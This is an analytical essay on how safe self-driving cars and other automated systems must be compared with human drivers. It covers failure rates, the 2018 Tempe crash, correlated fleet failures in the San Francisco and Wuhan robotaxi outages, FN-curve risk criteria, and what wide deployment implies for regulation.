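# How reliable automated systems must be: the case for a stricter standard than for humans, and how to set it

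## Reliability, failure rates and the dispute over self-driving cars

Reliability measures how rarely a system fails at its task. Engineers have long set reliability targets for aircraft, dams and power stations. When a machine takes over work that people used to do, their record of failures is a ready-made standard. A regulator can require the machine to match that record, require it to do better, or reject the comparison.

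Self-driving cars have the most data and the most developed debate about how reliable automated systems must be. A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, steers, brakes and accelerates by software, which typically works from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Crashes on US roads kill more than 36,000 people a year, nearly all of them with a human at the wheel. The dispute is over whether a self-driving car must be safer than a human driver before it goes on the road, and if so, by how much, a question Science News raised in *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* Answers range from "any safer at all" through "ten times safer" to a refusal to name a number. They differ partly because people disagree and partly because people use the same words for different things.

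### Failure rate, risk and safety

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind per unit of use: per mile, per hour, per trip, per medical case. Reliability can carry the same information the other way up, as the probability that a system gets through a given amount of use without failing. If the failure rate λ stays constant, the probability of covering d miles without a failure is

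R(d) = e^(−λd)

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles on average has about a 90% chance of finishing a 100-mile day without a failure, and a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 miles without one.

The usual way to calculate risk is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its size and add up the results. This gives the expected loss, which is useful but doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose the drivers of some large region kill 100 people a year, one at a time, and a fleet of automated cars replaces them. The fleet kills nobody in most years, but each year there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a software fault kills 5,000. The expected loss falls from 100 deaths a year to 50, but the worst year has fifty times as many deaths as before. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) warns of this combination of fewer "daily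 accidents" and a larger potential catastrophe.

Vehicle standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable. Engineers can measure a failure rate, but whether the risk is unreasonable is a judgement that more driving data cannot settle.

Reliability and safety are easy to confuse because so many accidents begin with something breaking. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) loosely defines a reliable system as one that seldom fails and a safe system as one that fails in a safe way. This distinction works well enough for a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. But it doesn't cover harm from a system in which nothing has broken, as in the best-known death involving a self-driving car.

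### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

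The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle". At each change the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not identify her as one person walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

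At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. After that second, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the design permitted, and the system was not designed to brake fully just to reduce the force of an impact. An alarm sounded. The operator, who had been looking down toward her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

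The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It was reliable in the narrow sense that it did what its specification called for, but it was plainly unsafe.

The same car also shows how an unreliable system can be safe. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 243 feet away. Within the braking limits that Uber had set, a stop from that speed takes roughly 140 feet. A version of the software that stopped for every object it could not identify would have halted about 100 feet short of her. It would also have halted for a good many things that were no danger to anyone, and as a means of getting across Tempe it would have been close to useless. (Nor would it have been safe in every respect. Drivers run into the back of cars that brake for no reason, so Uber's worry about false alarms was a sensible one.)

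The Uber car in Tempe does seem to have failed, since its task was to drive down the street without hitting anybody. But the fatal crash counts as a failure only if the car is judged against that task rather than its specification. If a required failure rate doesn't say which of the two defines a failure, a car that kills people can still meet it.

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking without fully replacing its function. The car's safety therefore depended on an operator, a company and a factory-fitted brake as well as on the software. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, has made this point for years. "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety,"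 she writes in *Engineering a Safer World*. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes this line against the common belief that the two rise together. Many safety measures don't make any part more reliable. *Beyond Normal Accidents* mentions interlocks, which block a machine from acting in a dangerous state, and connectors with color coding and matching shapes, which keep technicians from wiring them wrongly.

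### How often human drivers kill

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, counts everyone who dies within 30 days of a motor vehicle crash on a public road, including people outside the vehicles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled, down from 1.19 in 2024. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives NHTSA's newest estimate for the first half of 2026 as 16,750 deaths, a rate of 1.02. Rates are usually lower early in the year, so the fairer comparison is with the first half of 2025, when the rate was about 1.05, rather than with the full-year rate of 1.10.

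The death rate for human drivers changes over time. In 2021 it was 1.38 per 100 million vehicle miles, so a self-driving car that exactly matched that year's drivers would have been about 25% deadlier than the drivers of 2025. The rate also varies by place. NHTSA's estimates for early 2026 range from 0.47 in Minnesota to 1.60 in Mississippi, excluding Alaska, where the estimate is even lower but depends on only a few deaths.

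Aviation engineers usually state their limits per hour of flight, so anyone who wants to compare cars with aircraft has to convert. The rule is

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

At 30 mph, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles comes to 3.3 deaths per ten million hours (3.6 at the 2024 rate). That is one death in about 3 million hours, or about 346 years of continuous driving. At an assumed 60 mph, the hourly figure doubles to 6.6, although the risk per mile is the same.

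The fairest unit depends on where the danger lies. Flying is most dangerous around takeoff and landing, so a rate per mile favors long flights. In a discussion of automated cars and aircraft on a safety engineers' mailing list, Martyn (2019) asked whether "per trip" would be the more useful comparison. It may well be for a passenger deciding whether to get in, but a rate per mile is probably better for a city deciding how many cars to admit, since pedestrians face the traffic whoever is riding in it.

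A safety percentage is ambiguous without a unit. Suppose a company announces that its cars are "99.9% safe". The table below applies five readings of that claim to the 3.32 trillion miles Americans drove in 2025, counting each death as a failure. The right-hand column gives the actual 2025 record in the same unit.

| "99.9% safe" per... | Miles per death | US deaths in a year | Actual 2025 record |
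|---|---|---|---|
| mile | 1,000 | 3.3 billion | 99.9999989% |
| trip of 10 miles | 10,000 | 332 million | 99.999989% |
| hour at 30 mph | 30,000 | 111 million | 99.999967% |
| year of 12,000 miles | 12 million | 277,000 | 99.987% |
| lifetime of 600,000 miles | 600 million | 5,500 | 99.34% |

On the top line, the cars would kill about ten times the population of the United States every year, while on the bottom line they would be more than six times safer than the traffic of 2025. Both figures assume the same kind of failure. If "failure" could also mean a scraped bumper or a missed turn, the claim would be meaningless.

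### From promises to paying passengers

Between 2016 and 2019, the boldest claims about self-driving cars were based on very little driving. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reports that Elon Musk's 2016 plan for Tesla set the goal of a self-driving capability ten times safer than manual driving. In a message to a journalist, which Albert reprints in a history of the American car, Musk also claimed that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, would already prevent about half a million of the world's million-odd annual road deaths if every car had it. Halving deaths would make Autopilot twice as safe as manual driving. Musk was in effect arguing that this was safe enough to put the system in every car at once, even though his goal was a system ten times safer.

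After Herzberg's death, Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) pointed out that Uber's automated cars had covered only about 3 million miles, while human drivers averaged one death per 86 million miles. That makes the Uber cars' death rate nearly 29 times as high, but one death is a very small sample. By the formula above, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 3.4% chance of killing at least one person in its first 3 million miles. That chance is low enough to make the death alarming, but several companies were testing at the time, which raised the chance that at least one of them would have an early death. The Uber cars also had human operators, so the comparison was not purely between machine and person. *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?* (2019) concluded that the question would stay hard to answer until researchers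 settled how to measure safety and what counted as an automated vehicle.

Theory alone could not show whether self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. A computer's inability to drive drunk does not mean it will drive better than people, even though drunk driving accounts for a large share of road deaths. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* illustrates this with monkeys, which don't get drunk but can't drive safely either.

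Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. They have no operator on board to share the credit or the blame, which removes one source of confusion about their safety record, but the record is still disputed. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, maintains that nobody yet knows the answer, while The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts the reduction in danger at 80% to 90% for Waymo, a leading driverless taxi company.

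Asked whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she thought it would, and that her company talks about "when" its cars will be in a fatal crash, never "whether". Streetsblog's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) reports the exchange and adds that the company's plan appears to involve temporarily withdrawing cars for retesting. The NTSB is examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation of that crash in January 2026.

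### Three positions

The simplest position is that automated cars need only be as safe as human drivers. Its defenders start from the number of people human drivers already kill. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes human driving as a "mass-casualty system we have normalized", and if that is fair, requiring more than parity means keeping the more dangerous drivers on the road in the meantime. Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to Australia's transport regulators, goes further. It argues that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that driving by hand should be illegal once they pose less risk to third parties. The reference to third parties matters because a car could protect its passengers better than a human driver does and still be worse for cyclists, so even the simplest standard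 must specify whose risk is being compared.

Others want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers by a large margin. Some of them distrust the measurements and want room for error. Some think the public will tolerate fewer deaths from machines, and a press article that Stanford CIS reproduces assumes that automated vehicles will always face the higher standard. The *Proceedings* quoted earlier suggest another reason, which is that designing a system to be "as safe as current systems" may forfeit the chance of a considerably safer one. These reasons support different margins, because a margin that allows for measurement error should shrink as evidence comes in, while one based on public attitudes need not.

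Another group holds that no single number is enough. A fleet can kill fewer people overall while shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians, or while driving in some situations in a way that would be negligent in a person. Death rates also leave out some harms. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a local news site's collection of 55 reports of robot cars interfering with the San Francisco fire department. On this view, a fleet must meet several conditions, and a low average death rate can't make up for failing one of the others. A critic could reply that delaying a fire engine also leads to deaths, which a careful analyst could include in the total. That would address the complaint about omitted harms, but not the complaint about who bears them.

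Everyone would accept a car that was ten times safer than human drivers and had no weak spots. They would disagree about a car with a death rate 20% below the human average whose remaining victims were disproportionately cyclists. If that car replaced all driving in the United States, about 7,300 fewer people would die each year at 2025 rates. Someone who thinks parity with human drivers is enough would release it today. Someone who wants a large margin would wait for a better version. Someone who thinks no single number is enough would want the danger to cyclists dealt with first, even if the car were 80% safer than human drivers.

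## Deciding whether wide use calls for a stricter standard

The usual argument for holding machines to a stricter standard starts with a multiplication:

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

Americans drive the equivalent of 332 billion ten-mile trips a year. If a single piece of software drove all of them and killed somebody once in nine million trips, it would kill about 37,000 people a year. That rate sounds very safe for one driver, but no company would want to sell a product with that yearly death toll, and no official would want to have approved it. Some therefore argue that software that will drive everywhere must fail far less often than anyone would ask of one person.

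Human drivers in 2025 also had a record of one death in nine million trips. The software would kill about 37,000 people, as would the drivers it replaced. A large number of trips increases both totals by the same factor. If 37,000 deaths are a reason to demand better software, they are an equally good reason to demand better human drivers, and they were before self-driving cars existed. This objection from replacement defeats the simple form of the argument from scale.

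But the objection depends on four assumptions, and wide use can make any of them false. It assumes that only the total matters, not whether failures come one at a time or all at once. It also assumes that regulators know the software's failure rate about as well as they know the human one, that improving software costs at least as much as improving people's driving, and that software drives only the miles people would have driven anyway.

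### Copies that fail together

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that powerful technology magnifies mistakes, and compares an angry man who has only his fists with the same man holding a machine gun. The comparison is persuasive because a single loss of temper with a machine gun can kill hundreds of people within minutes, not because any rates are multiplied. Software that drives every car in a city poses a somewhat similar risk, since one fault or outside event can make many copies fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure.

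Suppose an operator runs N copies of a system, and each fails on a given day with probability p. The operator should expect Np failures a day, whether or not the copies have anything to do with each other. How far a particular day strays from that average depends on r, the correlation between any two copies. It is 0 if the failure of one copy gives no information about the others, and 1 if they all fail or none do. Each copy contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of copies contributes rp(1−p), so

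variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

A fleet of 100,000 cars with p = 0.001 averages 100 failures a day. If the cars fail independently, the variance is 99.9 and the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures. If r = 0.01, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises to 316.

A correlation of 0.01 is weak: when one car has failed, the chance that a particular other car fails on the same day rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, which nobody would notice by watching two cars. The correlation matters because 100,000 cars make about five billion pairs. In a fleet of that size, even a correlation of 0.00001 would double the variance in the number of failures per day, compared with independent failures.

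Since no day can have fewer than zero failures, a standard deviation of 316 around an average of 100 means mostly ordinary days and a few terrible ones. But r doesn't determine how bad those few days are. One fleet could have 90 failures on most days and about 10,000 on one day in a thousand, while another could have 68 on most days and about 3,200 on one day in a hundred. Both fleets average 100 failures a day and have r = 0.01, so a regulator who wants to know about the worst day has to ask about it directly.

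Lowering the average failure rate does little to reduce this spread. If engineers halve p and leave r alone, the standard deviation falls only from 316 to 224. To bring it back to 10, they would have to make each car about a thousand times more reliable. They could get the same result by making the cars fail independently, without improving any car's reliability. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation also stays at about 3.2 times the average however many cars join the fleet, whereas quadrupling a fleet of independent cars halves the spread relative to the average.

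Human drivers' failures are not fully independent either. Black ice or fog can cause many crashes on the same morning. But drivers differ in eyesight, caution and habits, and no single event makes all of them unable to handle an intersection. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that an event affecting hundreds of automated cars at once could cause clusters of severe crashes of a kind that human drivers are unlikely to have. Their examples are a power cut that disables traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a botched software update. If such clusters occurred, forecasts that assume random, independent failures would be wrong.

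### San Francisco and Wuhan

A power cut on December 20, 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request to a remote human to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer, which comes promptly on an ordinary day.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission an hour-by-hour account. Signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without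 outside help. In more than 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that the total overstates the cars' effect on traffic, because many things besides dark signals can cause such stops, including ordinary congestion.

At a later hearing, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any given time for its entire global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. CBS News counts 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that same day, so the bad stops were less than 1% of that number. But they all came on one evening, in one part of one city, while firefighters were trying to get through it. A regulator who looked only at the rate per intersection might have missed this and been satisfied.

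Waymo blames the backlog of requests for the stalled cars, while CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also mentions the loss of mobile networks, and says hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake. On either account, hundreds of cars needed the same resource at the same time. A comment published by Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as a separate problem.

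Three months later, on the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China, this time without a power cut. They belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A Chinese-language commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that some of the stopped cars were hit from behind. It attributes the stoppage to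 a lost connection to Baidu's servers, which would have triggered a rule telling each car to stop where it was. Neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed this explanation.

If the commentary is right, each car in Wuhan may have done what its designers intended. Stopping is sensible for a single car that can't determine how to proceed, and other drivers can go around it. But when a hundred cars stop at once, this safety measure creates a new danger by closing roads, and engineers will not find that danger by testing the cars one at a time.

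These events are good evidence that cars in a fleet can fail at the same time, but weaker evidence that such failures will kill people. The accounts of San Francisco and Wuhan report no deaths, partly because the cars are designed to stop when in doubt, which does less harm than speeding up. A flaw that made every car misread the same new road marking could do more harm, but nothing of that kind has happened on such a scale.

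Shared faults don't always cause failures all at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) lists recalls of Waymo cars that drove into flooded streets and of more than a hundred cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that failed to identify smoke. All the recalled Waymo cars shared a weakness, but each would fail only when it came to a flooded street. Faults like these raise the average failure rate but may not cause many failures on the same day, unless a storm floods the whole city.

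Dietterich's remedy is to build AI systems from several different models, so that a critical error in one need not make the whole system fail. The benefit again depends on r. If two models each make a mistake in 1% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about one case in 200, which is only half the error rate of a single model. Models trained on much the same data may well share mistakes, and AI agents built on one model are especially prone to this. Robotaxis from two companies with entirely different software can still stall on the same evening if they use the same mobile network.

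### Whether deaths at once should count for more

So far this shows only that wide use makes bad days worse. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could accept that, because the good days make up for it. People in industrial safety have long disputed whether a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred spread over a year, since a chemical plant may run for decades without a serious accident and then destroy a neighborhood.

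Engineers assess the risk of industrial plants with FN curves, which show, for each number of deaths n, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill n people or more. A regulator draws a line on the same chart and rejects any plant whose curve rises above it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed one point on such a line. For a single major industrial activity, the risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if engineers estimate its frequency at more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE derived its criteria from the risk at the Canvey Island installations on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

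To extend the line to other sizes of accident, somebody has to choose its slope. On a chart with logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A slope of 2 means it must be a hundred times as rare. Starting from HSE's point, the two slopes give these limits:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope 1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope 2 |
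|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The imaginary fleet described earlier cuts a region's expected deaths from 100 a year to 50, but carries a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a fault that kills 5,000. That risk exceeds the gentler limit by a factor of 5,000 and the steeper one by a factor of 500,000. A regulator who applied either limit would ban a fleet that saves 50 lives a year on average. The example shows how much the choice of slope matters, although HSE says that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and it isn't clear that 5,000 crashes across a region in one afternoon count as a single accident.

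Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steep slope builds in an aversion to multiple deaths and favors designs with less potential for large accidents. It adds that regulators' criteria vary widely. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj expresses this aversion in money. He values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of 2, each death counts as 700 million francs in an accident that kills 100 people, and as 7 billion in one that kills 1,000. One accident with 1,000 deaths is then as bad as a million separate deaths, which few people who ask for a steep slope can believe.

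Høj also finds a fault in the gentler slope. He describes two systems that just meet a line of slope 1. One can have only one kind of accident, and its expected loss is 0.01 deaths. The other can have accidents of every size, each exactly as frequent as the line permits, and its expected loss is 0.075 deaths. Both pass, although the second has 7.5 times as many expected deaths, because the line limits the frequency of each size of accident separately and not the total loss. Høj also quotes the statisticians Evans and Verlander, who in 1997 called such criteria incoherent. They preferred to minimize the average harm from accidents, and they defined harm to include whatever makes large accidents worse.

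That seems the better approach, but large accidents are still a concern. Høj recommends estimating and counting their indirect consequences, which are considerable for a fleet. A hundred crashes in an hour can exhaust a city's ambulances, so that people die who would otherwise have lived. Passengers lose a service they had come to depend on. The political consequences can also affect companies that did nothing wrong. After the Wuhan outage, in which police reported no injuries, China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Licensing resumed gradually after a review that ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's customers in Wuhan waited about four months, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*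 (2026) reports that the service came back only in outlying districts. If robotaxis save lives, a freeze like that leads to deaths, and an analyst should count them among the consequences of the failure that caused it.

Deaths that happen at once therefore deserve some extra weight, but an analyst can estimate most of that weight by assessing each consequence separately. These consequences come nowhere near the million-to-one ratio that a slope of 2 implies.

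### Misjudging a driver that everyone shares

A regulator who wrongly approves driving software can do far more harm than an examiner who passes one bad driver, because the same software can drive many cars. A person who is twice as dangerous as the average driver and drives 12,000 miles a year adds only about 0.00013 expected deaths a year. Software that is 20% more dangerous than the average driver and drives all American miles would add about 7,300 deaths a year.

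In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. The cars react quickly but rely too much on their quick reactions, and they miss subtle signs of trouble ahead. Engineers can find no particular defect to repair, so regulators have no grounds for a recall, and a standard that requires only the absence of unreasonable risk would let the cars stay. Yet the city could be far more dangerous than it is today. Societies put up with 18-year-old drivers because there are few of them, they soon become better drivers, and everyone else on the road compensates for their mistakes, but in Koopman's city nobody is left to compensate.

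This is a strong argument against a standard that lets software drive if it could pass for a person the state already licenses. The licensing standard is a minimum for individuals, and a minimum that is harmless when only a few drivers are at it becomes the average when every driver is. But the thought experiment doesn't defeat the objection from replacement. The drivers the software replaces are mostly older than 18, and together they would have caused fewer deaths. A regulator who demands a positive risk balance, meaning no more harm than the replaced drivers would have caused, already has a reason to keep Koopman's fleet off the road. Because the fleet falls short of parity, the thought experiment gives no reason to demand more than parity.

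A better case for a stricter rate comes from the regulator's uncertainty about the failure rate, though it is easy to overstate. Suppose a regulator thinks a new automated driver is equally likely to be half as deadly as people or one and a half times as deadly. If it takes over all driving in the United States, it will kill either about 18,000 or about 55,000 people a year. The expected number is still about 37,000, the same as with human drivers. Errors in estimating how deadly each driver is cancel across millions of separate people, keeping the total close to the average, but they can't cancel when every car has the same driver. In terms of the variance formula, the unknown failure rate is a common cause shared by all the copies.

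Selection does change the average. Suppose several companies submit software that is truly 10% worse than human drivers, and the tests are noisy enough that one version in five looks better than human. A regulator who approves every version that tests better than human will approve only versions that are actually worse. Driving examiners make this mistake too, but each of their mistakes puts only one person on the road. So while the evidence is thin, it makes sense to set the required rate somewhat below the human one as a margin for uncertainty. That margin should shrink as the software accumulates miles.

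### What a fix is worth

Failures in shared software are harder to excuse than human failures because one repair improves every copy. Governments decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost by putting a value on each death it prevents, called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation has used a figure of a little over $13 million in recent years, rounded here to $13 million.

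A driving course that made one ordinary motorist 10% less likely to be in a fatal crash would prevent about 0.000013 deaths a year, a benefit worth about $170 a year. Few people would call the motorist careless for declining the course if it cost $500 a year. Now suppose engineers can make the same 10% improvement in a robotaxi's software for a one-time cost of $50 million. Each car drives 50,000 miles a year and, before the improvement, has the 2025 death rate of human drivers.

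| Cars with the software | Deaths prevented a year | Value a year | Time to repay $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000055 | $715 | 70,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | $715,000 | 70 years |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | $71.5 million | 8 months |
| 1 million | 55 | $715 million | 4 weeks |

For a fleet of 1,000 cars the fix is a poor use of money, since the same $50 million could save more lives elsewhere. For 100,000 cars it would be hard to defend not making it. With a million cars, even a 0.7% reduction in deaths would be worth $50 million within a year. The general condition is that a one-time fix is worth making when

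cost of the fix < copies × miles per copy × deaths prevented per mile × value of a statistical life

The number of copies appears on one side only, so the wider the use, the smaller the improvement that reasonable care demands.

This argument avoids the objection from replacement because it doesn't depend on showing that the software does more harm than people did. Human drivers' record reflects how much it was worth spending to improve them, given that they mostly have to learn one at a time. If a cheap repair would make the software better than human drivers, software that only matches their record is worse than it needs to be.

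This reasoning applies only to costs that a company pays once, such as engineering and testing. If a better sensor costs $2,000 a car, it is equally worthwhile for one car or a million. People are also somewhat easier to improve in bulk than the example of the driving course implies, since a lower speed limit or a guard rail protects all of them. And the condition doesn't set a fixed failure rate. The care required depends on which repairs are available at the time, so it is more naturally a duty to keep improving than a number to reach before release. HSE imposes a similar duty on industry by requiring companies to keep tolerable risks as low as reasonably practicable. It notes that regulators may deliberately favor safety, so that a company must act unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

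### More driving

Automation sometimes adds activity instead of replacing what humans already do. If rides become cheaper, people take more of them, adding miles that nobody would have driven otherwise. Koopman argues that because of this extra travel, automated cars could increase total deaths even if they are moderately safer than human drivers.

The extra driving that automation encourages is most likely to raise total deaths when the cars are no safer, or barely safer, than human drivers. If the death rate per mile falls by a fraction s, total deaths rise once mileage grows by more than s/(1−s). At parity, any extra driving increases total deaths. For cars that are 20% safer, the threshold is 25% more driving, which is easy to imagine when people can sleep or work on the way. For cars that are 80% safer, driving would have to grow fivefold.

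Koopman would therefore count deaths per person in the population as well as per mile. He also points out that automated cars as safe as human-driven ones are still more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit. A fleet that drew passengers away from buses and trains could raise deaths even if no more people traveled, and it would do further harm if the transit system then ran short of money.

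A reader of his essay replied that this treats all extra trips as a loss. A trip to a friend's house has value to somebody who couldn't make it before, and society regularly accepts some risk for the sake of mobility. For example, it doesn't limit traffic on interstate highways to 40 mph, although doing so could save lives. The reply is right about trips that nobody would otherwise have made, but it doesn't apply to trips that people would have made more safely by train. The argument is also stronger for the passenger, who chose the risk along with the trip, than for a pedestrian on the route, who consented to neither.

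Induced use is therefore a reason to require a lower failure rate per mile, provided that somebody estimates how much extra driving there will be. But total harm is the harm per mile multiplied by the number of miles driven, so a city can also reduce it by charging for road use or limiting the number of cars.

### Correcting every copy at once

Copies of a system can fail together, but a company can also correct them together. When a human driver learns from a near miss, other drivers go on making the same mistake. Within days of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was sending its whole fleet an update with more information about regional outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went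 dark* that earlier in December the company had issued a software recall because some of its cars were passing stopped school buses.

If anything, this is a reason to be less strict at the start, since a well-run fleet's failure rate should be highest on the day of release. But fast correction lowers the average failure rate over time and does much less about the first bad day, because engineers can't repair a shared weakness that nobody has found. On July 4, 2026, after the December repairs, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides, which let public safety workers take control of a car, had not worked as designed. This doesn't mean that the December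 repairs failed, since they were made for a power cut, but it shows that more than one kind of event could stop many of the fleet's cars at once.

An update can also make many cars fail together. Koopman and Widen describe a defective update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. The obvious precaution is to send each update to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 cars goes further and divides them into ten groups with different software, so that cars fail together only within their own group. The average stays at 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation falls from 316 to about 100.

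Dividing a fleet among ten versions delays good updates for most of the cars. Engineers must also maintain all ten versions, and the cost of repairing each is spread over only a tenth of the cars. Making the cars more alike lowers the average failure rate but raises the chance that many cars will fail on the same day. A standard that rewards only a low average therefore pushes companies toward fleets of identical cars.

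### A lower average rate or a limit on failing together

Wide use supports requiring a lower average failure rate, mainly because one repair fixes every copy of the software. This reason gets stronger with each car added, and it applies even if the software already drives as safely as humans. Extra driving prompted by the cars also supports a lower rate, but only to the extent that it actually occurs and the city doesn't address it in other ways. Uncertainty about software shared by every car justifies a temporary safety margin. None of these three reasons establishes a round figure such as ten times safer.

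Regulators should limit common-cause failure directly, which is far less burdensome than tightening the limit on average risk. Tightening the average enough to control joint failure would require the thousandfold improvement of the earlier example and keep many good cars off the road. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, separates the two requirements for engineering in general, with one limit on the risk to any individual, another on accidents with many deaths, and an economic calculation beside them.

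Officials have mostly responded to the stoppages in this way, and none of the following proposals would require the cars to crash less often per mile. A draft mandatory standard in China would require an automated car's onboard system to work out a reasonable course of action when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网科技. Lurie asked California for a working override and for proof that automated fleets can handle large-scale incidents. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards that would, on paper, keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, wants rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

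A regulator could set a more exact standard by applying the FN curve to stopped cars, limiting how often an operator may have 10, 100 or 1,000 of them stuck in one district at the same time. The operator would then have to show how many cars depend on each server, network and team of remote staff, and what the cars do when one of these fails.

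## Judging whether public demand for safer machines should count

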